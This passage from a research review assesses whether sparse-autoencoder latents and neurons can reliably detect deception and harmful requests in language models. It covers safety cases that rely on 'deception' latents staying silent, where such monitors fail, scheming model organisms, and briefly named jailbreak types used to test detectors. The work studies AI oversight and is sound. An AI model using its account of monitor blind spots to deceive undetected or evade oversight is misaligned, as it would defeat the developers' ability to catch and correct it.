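The second version was more realistic, with features that ranged in frequency from about 3 in every million activations to about 6 in every 100. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three each recovered between 7% and 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, as expected from the bias toward common concepts. The SAEs would probably have missed a rare feature for scheming.

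This is a hard test because the features interfere strongly with one another. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, so twenty active features add interference of about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45, to the reading of a feature whose own strength is about 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, 160 active features with random directions would add only about 0.26, so real models may be easier in this respect.

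However, the artificial features occurred independently of one another, and correlated features cause problems such as hedging. The team also tried a separate benchmark with correlated features. At *k* = 20, the four SAEs explained 77% to 90% of the variance. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

### SAEs for random networks

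Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual interpretability scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged from each label whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent.

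For the largest model, the trained and random versions got similar scores, but for the smallest models, the random versions scored worse. Scores were close to chance in a control that used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

Random networks may score well because they preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, *x* = *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

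Wx = (WD)z

The result is a sum of the same few items with new directions. An SAE could find a latent for the word "bank" in that sum, and the label would be accurate even though the network can't use the word. Similarly, a network that can't lie could have a latent that detects the word "lie".

Heap and colleagues did find that latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens than latents in random networks, most of which responded to only one token or a few. This suggests that the later-layer latents in trained networks represented something more abstract. The standard scores did not measure this difference.

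### Random parts in the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. They used three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each latent fires are random and never change. The thresholds and the decoder learn.
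- With a soft-frozen decoder, the latents' directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
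| Classifier accuracy, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Classifier accuracy, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The classifiers had to identify properties such as a news story's topic or a review's sentiment, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The editing test used facts such as Paris being in France. The researchers copied some latent strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model put Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. Labels also fitted the soft-frozen latents about as well as the fully trained ones, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90.

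A random direction can classify text almost as well as a learned one. Among 74,000 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a single "deception" latent with an accuracy of 0.7 would be weak evidence that the SAE had learned anything about deception.

But the paper's summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of one-latent accuracy and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the tests may have missed some real differences.

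The soft-frozen baseline isn't fully random either, because it can learn a good deal about the model's features. A direction made of 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts feature satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, a latent could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature at right angles to its start. In that test, the explained variance fell to 0.69, but the one-latent accuracy was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68.

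The editing score has another weakness as a test of individual latents, because the researchers trained a mask to choose which latents to copy, and a trained mask can combine many imperfect latents into a useful edit. A good score shows that the dictionary as a whole can control the fact, even if no single latent represents it.

### The case for neurons

Neurons are the obvious alternative if latents are not clearly the model's own units. A feedforward network passes each neuron's value through a nonlinear function separately, so mixing the values first would change the result, whereas rotating the residual stream leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Finding neurons also requires no second network, so there is no reconstruction error and no dependence on an SAE's random seed. Researchers had turned away from neurons because many of them respond to unrelated things.

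In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons and latents as parts for tracing circuits. They looked for the smallest set of parts that determines whether Llama 3.1 8B continues a sentence with a singular or plural verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Earlier comparisons used the feedforward network's output, which mixes the contributions of its neurons. Using the neurons directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

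Latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits until the team switched to a better method of estimating each part's influence. With that method, about 200 neurons were enough. Setting all the others to their average values barely changed the model's preference for the right verb, while setting only those 200 to their averages almost eliminated it.

This shows that a computation can be described as compactly with neurons as with latents, at least for four simple sentence patterns. It doesn't show whether people can understand what each neuron does.

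In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that individual neurons can mostly be interpreted. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these units had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

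Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and thinks researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts may have started with one concept and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the string "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. But the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

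*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, gives more precise measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the model relies mostly on strong activations, which are also the easiest to explain. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a passage would activate the neuron. In another test, replacing neurons' strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions prevented 73% of the damage that removing the neurons would have caused.

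The 95% figure has the same limitation as the interpretability scores for latents, because the judge only had to distinguish activating passages from random text. The predicted-activation result is stronger evidence, since it measures whether the descriptions capture the information the model relies on.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpret these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic developed to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

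One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B became active for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron added "John" in both cases, although the inputs look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap estimate that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They also found that a neuron's output has roughly the same meaning across most layers.

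A neuron with a clear output isn't necessarily a good detector. Using the "John" neuron to detect discussions of the Bible would produce false alarms on discussions of hacking. A concept can also be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. In Part 2 of the same work, neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

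The choice of text may matter as much for neurons as for SAEs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responded to the two Goodfire studies by asking for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. A safety team most needs explanations that hold on unusual inputs like these.

Even if neurons are the right units for feedforward networks, they don't replace SAEs everywhere. The residual stream has no neurons, and a developer may want to know what information it holds at a given point, regardless of which neurons put it there.

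### What supports the latents

The overlap between dictionaries is far too high to be chance. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.016. A similarity of 0.7 is about 45 times as large, so even a dictionary with millions of random latents would almost certainly contain no match. Something in the activations must determine the shared latents, but as the random networks show, it could be a property of the text rather than something the model has learned. Training SAEs on both a model and a copy with random weights could help distinguish the two explanations.

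Steering provides evidence about the model itself. When Templeton and colleagues amplified a secrecy latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model planned to lie, which would be hard to explain if the direction played no role in its computation. Reproducible latents also seem to steer better. Delisle and Tan used small groups of important latents to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". After they excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction, the success rate rose from 0% to 31.9% in Pythia 1.4B and to 9.0% in GPT-2.

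Steering can't show that the model uses a direction as a single unit. Amplifying a latent that combines color and shape, such as "red triangle", would make the model write about red triangles even if the model represents color and shape separately. A "secrecy" latent could also combine concepts that the model represents separately.

The metrics' poor performance also doesn't show that the method is useless. If a random network and a trained one get the same interpretability score, we can't use the score to distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one, but a good one might still exist. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both make this point about their own results. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

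A more radical defense is to give up the claim that latents are the model's units and treat an SAE as a form of clustering. Clustering divides data into groups without assuming that one division is correct. A TopK SAE with *k* = 1 is almost exactly a clustering method, since it assigns each activation to a single latent. Two analysts might group the same shoppers differently, and both groupings could help predict what the shoppers will buy. Likewise, two SAEs could both be useful even if they share few latents. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe SAE latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

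Korznikov and colleagues object that researchers label, amplify and remove latents one at a time, which only makes sense if each latent means something by itself. They also argue that groups of latents do little better than single ones, because classifiers using five latents from a trained SAE beat the best frozen baseline by only 3% to 8%. That is still a real advantage, and five latents are a small part of a dictionary. The result therefore doesn't refute the clustering view, but that view requires less of the latents than most safety proposals do.

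Some researchers now care less about finding the model's own units. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term goal of breaking models into interpretable components, and toward research that could help with safety within 18 months. If latents only have to be useful, a team can judge them by how well they work for a particular task. But the team then has no general reason to expect a latent that worked on one kind of deception to work on another, so it has to test each new use separately.

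## What a firing latent and a silent latent each show

An auditor watching a latent labeled "deception" might want to claim presence, meaning that the model is representing deception now, or absence, meaning that it isn't. The auditor might also want to claim completeness, meaning that they have a list of everything the model represents, so nothing dangerous can be missing from it. Researchers call the hope of making AI safe with such a list enumerative safety.

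The easiest claim to support is that a concept is present, because one reliable latent is enough, however poor the rest of the dictionary is. Claiming that a concept is absent requires ruling out every other reason its latent could have stayed silent. Claiming that the firing latents show every concept present requires doing this for all other concepts, including those nobody has thought of.

### The argument from silence

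*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* discusses a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy) that relies on certain features staying silent. Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched the case, in which developers look for features such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these are active more than a handful of times during deployment, the developers withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. Applied to deception and an SAE, the argument needs five premises.

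| Premise | What could make it false | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents its deception as a feature | The deception comes from many separate habits | In a model trained to deceive, remove the suspected feature and see whether the deception stops |
| The SAE has a latent for the feature | The feature is too rare, or the SAE divides it among other latents | Train several SAEs on text that includes deception, and look for the latent in each |
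| The latent fires in this case | A more specific latent has absorbed the case, or the reading is below the threshold | Test the latent on new and varied examples, including deception of evaluators |
| The label lets the auditor find the latent | The label is wrong, or the auditor overlooks it among millions | Use the label to predict where the latent fires, including on near misses |
| Nothing relevant lies in the reconstruction error | The error contains missing features, or nonlinear error hides a signal | Train a probe for deception on the error alone |

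Every check needs examples of deception, but the probe on the error doesn't require knowing which latent to look for. Even if the probe finds nothing, a latent could still be missing, since missing features don't always leave an error.

In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind questions whether a model's knowledge must take the form of features. His example is a chess player, who probably has a mental representation of the board but may not have one of the rule for moving a knight. Circuits and rules of thumb could produce the right moves without it. Similarly, a model that learned to please its users might mislead them without representing that it is doing so. Strategic deception seems more likely to involve explicit features, because a bluff depends on keeping track of what the opponent believes. But those features might represent who believes what,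 and no single one would have to look like "deception".

The relevant latent can also be hard to spot among those that fire. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latent for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the one for California was the 97th. Ranking latents by their estimated influence on the answer worked better. Eight of the top ten by this measure were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most, compared with three of the ten most active. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. The influence estimate also compares two possible answers, so an auditor would need to know which output to suspect.

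### An example with invented numbers

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the SAE has a deception latent, a 0.6 chance that the latent fires in a given case of deception, and a 0.9 chance that its label is right. The auditor then detects the case with probability

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432

or about 43%. Suppose also that the alarm goes off in 2% of honest conversations, and that the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a conversation is deceptive. The table shows what to expect in 1,000 such conversations.

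| | Deceptive | Honest | Share that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 43 | 18 | 71% |
| No alarm | 57 | 882 | 6% |

An alarm raises the auditor's estimated probability of deception from 10% to 71%, but silence only lowers it to 6%. For silence to lower it to 1%, the auditor would have to detect about 91% of cases, which would require each of the three probabilities to be about 0.97. The calculation also assumes that the model represents its deception as a feature. If the probability of that is only 0.9, the detection rate falls to 39%.

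Most conversations are much less likely to be deceptive than these. If 1 in 10,000 is deceptive, a million conversations include 100 deceptive ones. The alarm catches about 43 of them and also goes off in about 20,000 honest conversations, so about 0.2% of alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.004%. The alarm could still help narrow a search, since a conversation that triggers it is about 22 times as likely to be deceptive as the average one.

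Watching more conversations doesn't solve the problem of silence, because the same dictionary and label are in use every time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model deceives in every conversation of a certain kind, and otherwise it never does. The chance that the auditor has no correctly labeled latent to watch is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Even if the alarm never goes off falsely and stays silent forever, the remaining suspicion is

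(0.1 × 0.28) / (0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9) ≈ 0.03

More conversations of the same kind cannot lower it below 3%. If absorption keeps the latent silent throughout such conversations, the limit is higher.

### The topic of deception and the act of deceiving

A false alarm rate of 2% may be an underestimate if the latent responds to deception as a topic. A model needs to represent deception to recognize a scam or explain why it won't lie, and the latent could fire in both cases while the model is being honest.

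The passages that most activated the latents in Claude 3 Sonnet show how broad these topics are. The top passages for the "treacherous turns" latent included complaints about companies that change their terms after an acquisition or add advertising once they dominate a market. Templeton and colleagues also asked the model innocuous questions about itself and found that latents for destructive AI and entrapment were active. They caution that this doesn't imply malicious goals. The model might use a latent for harmful AI to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

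*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists deception features with labels such as "secret", "disclosure" and "confidentiality and secrecy", along with several versions of "reveal". One of these features is in the model's first layer, where a latent can respond to little more than the words themselves. The paper also amplifies or suppresses the most common of these features and counts how often the model's deceptive behavior changes. Such a change shows that a feature can influence deception, but amplifying a feature related to secrets could make the model more secretive even if that feature plays no part when the model deceives on its own. An auditor therefore also needs to know when the feature is active without intervention.

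Combining latents is one way to separate the act of deception from the topic. A reply to Goldowsky-Dill in defense of the safety case suggests an alarm that goes off when a latent for harmful intent is active and latents that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not. In the invented example, suppose this rule cuts false alarms from 2% to 0.2%, but the "fictional character" latent also fires in a fifth of real cases and blocks the alarm. An alarm would then be stronger evidence of deception, raising a 10% suspicion to about 95% instead of 71%. But detection would fall from 43% to 35%, so silence would be slightly weaker evidence that there is none, leaving a suspicion of nearly 7%. The rule would also fail completely for a model that treated its own deception as role-play.

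### Rare events and new models

Goldowsky-Dill points out a difficulty in learning the features that such a safety case needs. A feature for catastrophic intent must almost never be active in ordinary use, so ordinary use provides almost no examples for training the SAE or labeling the latent. Developers therefore have to find examples elsewhere, and each source has a weakness:

- They could train the SAE on the model as it was before safety training, but the latents might not carry over to the finished model.
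- They could give the model transcripts of harmful behavior that it didn't write, but reading about an act may not activate the same features as performing it.
- They could instruct the model to behave badly, but a safe model should refuse to take catastrophic actions.
- They could alter its activations to make it misbehave, but a dictionary learned from the altered model might not fit the original.

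Evidence is easier to gather for less extreme features. A model can lie harmlessly while acting as a dishonest car salesman or playing a party game such as Mafia, in which some players hide their roles. A latent learned from these lies might also fire when the model assures a programmer that code with a hidden backdoor is safe. Goldowsky-Dill thinks developers could gather enough evidence to conclude that it probably would, but would struggle to be highly confident.

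Testing the transfer would require realistic model organisms. Goldowsky-Dill thinks it is feasible to make models with poisoned training data, but difficult to make convincing schemers. Developers could instead wait to catch a real schemer and study it, which he calls risky.

Much of the earlier evidence no longer applies when there is a new model. Its activations are different, so developers have to train another SAE, find its deception latent and repeat the tests. In the invented example, if each of the three probabilities is 0.1 lower for the new model, detection falls from 43% to 28%, and developers who relied on the old figures wouldn't notice the drop.

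### Does safety need a complete list?

Some researchers hoped that a complete dictionary would support much stronger claims. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives the example of the claim that a model will never lie. Ordinary tests estimate average behavior on a particular range of inputs, but this claim also covers the worst case on inputs nobody has tried. With a complete set of features, researchers might be able to check the features instead of every possible input. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative. Any capable model will have features for deception, so besides listing the features, researchers would have to show that the deception features never lead the model to deceive anyone.

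Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly hopes that looking inside a model might allow all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, to be blocked systematically. At present, people discover jailbreaks only by trying them.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues against his earlier view that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He says it seems extremely hard to prove that a model has no circuits for deception, and asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of the model would be enough.

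One commenter proposed running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of the model, any deception in the remaining 0.1% would be left out. Another commenter objected that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50% of even the small parts of models they describe.

According to another reply, an SAE's reconstruction can carry information its labels don't describe, for example in the exact strengths of the latents. In the toy SAE from the start of the report, the label "French text" is the same at a strength of 4.0 or 4.1, but a later layer could use the difference as a signal. Running the model on reconstructions alone would preserve that signal.

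*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team stopped pursuing complete understanding and turned to work it can test on concrete safety problems. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin writes that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Nanda still wants interpretability among a developer's safeguards, because its failures may differ from those of methods that look only at outputs. He is less sure what will happen if AI systems do the research, since they might be able to inspect every latent in detail.

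Sam Marks of Anthropic agrees that SAEs should disappoint people who relied on a complete and accurate decomposition, but he never thought safety depended on one. He doubts that exhaustive interpretability is much more valuable than approximate interpretability, and he argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague version should already be useful. The Google DeepMind team also looked for immediate practical benefits, but Marks and Nanda disagree about what its disappointing results with SAE probes show. Nanda thinks a complete dictionary of clear concepts should have done better. Marks replies that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalize better than linear probes, so the tests are weak evidence about whether SAE dictionaries are complete.

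Marks's position makes sense when researchers can treat a latent as a lead and follow it up by other means. It doesn't support the argument from silence, because one missing latent can matter even if the rest of the dictionary is excellent.

He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the rest lies in overseeing a known kind of thinking when no data can isolate it. For example, one model might tell people what it believes, and another might tell them what it thinks they believe. Whenever the people are right, both models give the same answer, so those examples can't train a probe to distinguish them. Even an incomplete dictionary could help if it had separate latents for the two kinds of thinking.

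Marks's evidence comes from a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. He and his colleagues used SAE latents to remove gender's influence without labeled data that separated it from profession. Researchers later found that simply deleting gendered words also worked well, which made Marks less confident that the SAE method would succeed on harder problems.

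Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice, because a team willing to put so much effort into interpretability could create the missing data instead. Strategic deception may be an exception because clear examples are scarce, but that scarcity would also make it hard to verify that a deception latent works.

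## Detecting harmful requests and other known concepts

Harmful requests are a fairer first test for SAEs than deception, because researchers have thousands of labeled examples and can count what a detector misses. They can also compare SAEs with linear probes, a strong baseline that takes little compute and needs only the labeled examples. An SAE must first train on a very large sample of activations, so it should offer something that a probe doesn't.

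Researchers expected SAE probes to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, enough to exploit many accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as punctuation. An SAE probe restricted to a few latents can exploit fewer of them. If one of its latents represented harmful intent itself, the probe should keep working when the wording of the requests changed.

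### Google DeepMind's study of harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this prediction in March 2025. Their detectors used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to classify whether a user's request was harmful. A request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak had made the model comply, so a detector could not succeed just by predicting refusals.

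The team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests. They also put some harmful-sounding text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution examples used different disguises and came from different collections, one of which was made up of requests that merely sound toxic.

| | Training | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Four, including a role-play prompt and a computer-generated suffix | Two others, including an "evil confidant" prompt |
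| Innocent tasks | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent did worse and could not fit the training data. Probes using five or more latents came close to the linear probe on new examples from the training distribution, but they transferred worse to the out-of-distribution set. The team had predicted that they would transfer better.

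The team suspected that the public SAEs had been trained on too little chat data. Their training data was ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own replies. Further training on real conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe, which fits the earlier finding that an SAE trained on chat represents refusal better. But adding the harmful and harmless prompts themselves to this extra training made no significant difference, and it should have helped if the SAEs had only lacked examples. The team thought their measurements might be too noisy to show a small effect.

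They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction. This probe could use every latent, so any loss of performance had to come from what the reconstruction left out or distorted. With the original SAE, the score fell by only 0.0018 on new examples from the training distribution, but by 0.048 out of distribution. The fine-tuned SAE reduced the out-of-distribution loss to 0.039. If these are differences in AUROC, the measure the team used for the linear probe, the original SAE's reconstruction raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs out of distribution from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. A developer who tested only on data from the training distribution would have concluded that the SAE kept almost everything relevant.

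### Four explanations for the gap

Smith and colleagues offered four explanations, which correspond to different faults and call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Related SAE error | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | None, but the latents are not the units a safety team needs | Perhaps none |
| The latents represent the right concepts imperfectly | Splitting, absorption or hedging | Better training methods |
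| The dictionary lacks some of the necessary directions | Missing features | Larger or more specialized dictionaries |
| The latents represent misleading cues as well as they represent the real signal | None, since a perfect dictionary would contain both | Removing those latents by hand |

The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. The drop in performance from probing the reconstruction is direct evidence that the SAE discards useful information, and the improvement from chat training suggests that some of this information concerns concepts the SAE had not learned. Misleading cues seem less likely to be the main cause, because the team had already removed the ones they found. They also considered whether people define harmful intent too vaguely for a few latents to capture it, but then the linear probe's success would be surprising.

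### How reliable is the linear probe?

A near-perfect linear probe isn't typical. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other data. Google DeepMind's result may differ partly because it was measured by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If every prompt in a new collection scored 3 points higher, AUROC would not change, but a fixed threshold might flag all of them. DeepMind's training set also contained several kinds of disguise, so the probe may have learned to ignore disguises in general.

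*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a probe threshold set on one collection of prompts does not work on another. On an independent set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. However, a probe trained on a base model ranked prompts about as well in two models derived from it, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Developers may therefore be able to reuse a probe after some model updates, but they still have to recalibrate it and measure its false alarms.

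### 113 datasets and four hard conditions

Harmful intent is only one concept, and it might happen to suit linear probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one statement logically follows from another. They looked for an SAE advantage under four conditions that make a probe hard to train:

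- Scarce data, with as few as 2 training examples and at most 1,024.
- Unbalanced classes, where positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- Wrong labels, with up to half the labels flipped at random.
- Shifted test data in eight of the tasks, for example with the text translated or historical figures replaced by cartoon characters.

The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents. The baselines were logistic regression, which is a linear probe, and four other standard classifiers, all applied to the raw activations. For the first two conditions, the team simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and measures that one on test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options, so any improvement in test AUROC from including them would show what SAEs add to an existing set of tools.

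Without this rule, adding a second method can appear to help even when it is no better than the first. Suppose two methods each have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each independently scores 0.89 or 0.91 on a test set with equal probability. Keeping whichever scores higher on the test gives an average of 0.905. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe making a similar mistake. SAEs seemed to win on some very noisy datasets until the researchers stopped choosing the winner by its test score.

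With plentiful, balanced data, SAE probes scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average test score. With scarce or unbalanced data, they scored best in validation on more tasks, up to 40, but including them did not raise the average test score. Validation data could not guide the choice when labels were wrong or the test data had shifted, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both cases.

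One latent shows how a probe can fail on shifted data. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. The latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation, and a test in English would not have revealed it.

The team also tested whether misleading latents caused such failures. They asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank the eight latents in a probe by how relevant their labels were, then kept only the most relevant. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of the three tasks they examined, much less than the shift had lowered it. The relevant latents themselves seem to generalize poorly, which supports the explanation that SAEs represent the right concepts imperfectly.

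Newer SAE designs have not clearly solved the problem. Across eight types of SAE, from the 2023 ReLU version to the Matryoshka version, probe performance rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant. SAEs with more active latents per input (a higher L0) gave better probes, while the total number of latents made little difference. Minimizing the number of active latents therefore seems to make detection worse.

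### Combining evidence from a whole prompt

Anthropic had earlier reported a more favorable result on prompts related to biological weapons. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts and compared SAE latents with raw activations. They found that it helped to use max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, so a dangerous phrase near the beginning could still affect the classification.

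The latents did best on prompts translated into other languages or written in encodings such as base64, where their AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The SAE used in this test was trained on a mix that was 90% biology. But raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Max-pooling makes about 100 times as many latents available per prompt, and the researchers suspected that this let the classifier fit peculiarities of the synthetic text.

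They also trained a classifier to recognize dangerous requests from the reconstruction error alone. It performed about as well as classifiers using the latents or the full activations. Where the latents had done worse, adding this classifier's predictions to them closed the gap. Shrinkage might explain these results, since it leaves a small part of each active latent's direction in the error.

Kantamneni and colleagues argue that the comparison used too weak a rival. Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled each coordinate of the raw activations separately, but a single coordinate of the residual stream means little. If two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), the result is (3, 3), a vector that the model never held. A better method is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token:

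score = Σ wₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights wₜ are the softmax of xₜ · q

Here *xₜ* is the activation at token *t*, the learned vector *q* picks out the tokens that matter, and the learned vector *v* detects the concept. The softmax makes the weights positive, with a sum of 1.

On a random sample of 60 tasks, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the rival methods 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% once the rivals included attention probes. Most of the apparent advantage had come from using the whole prompt, which doesn't require an SAE. The team did not have Anthropic's biology data, so SAEs may still have a real advantage there. Bricken and colleagues had suggested trying attention-based pooling.

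### Steering and unlearning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods for both detection and steering, using 500 concepts in each of four layers of Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from the labels of SAE latents and had GPT-4o mini write examples. The test examples included near misses, which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, another model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

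| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only small additions to a model's weights. In the two SAE rows, choosing a latent by its label gave an AUROC of 0.695, while using labeled examples to find a better latent raised this to 0.917. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words rather than broader ideas. But even the better latents barely outperformed a classifier that only counted words.

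The linear probe, one of the best detectors, was worse than the SAE at steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, similarly found that some latents mainly respond to patterns in the text, others mainly affect what the model writes, and few do both well. To find latents that affect the model's writing, they amplified each latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether its associated words became more likely.

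Keeping only latents that passed this test gave steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, two to three times the scores Wu and colleagues had reported and fairly close to LoRA. But SAEs without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387 in the same setup, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement. It also discards many latents, so it doesn't help a developer who needs one of them. For safety, the split means that a latent that makes a model deceptive when amplified might be poor at detecting deception, and one that detects it well might have no effect when amplified.

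Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the labels instead in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. Steering with these latents scored close to LoRA on several of the sites but still below prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so some of the gain may come from simpler concepts. The method requires labeled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

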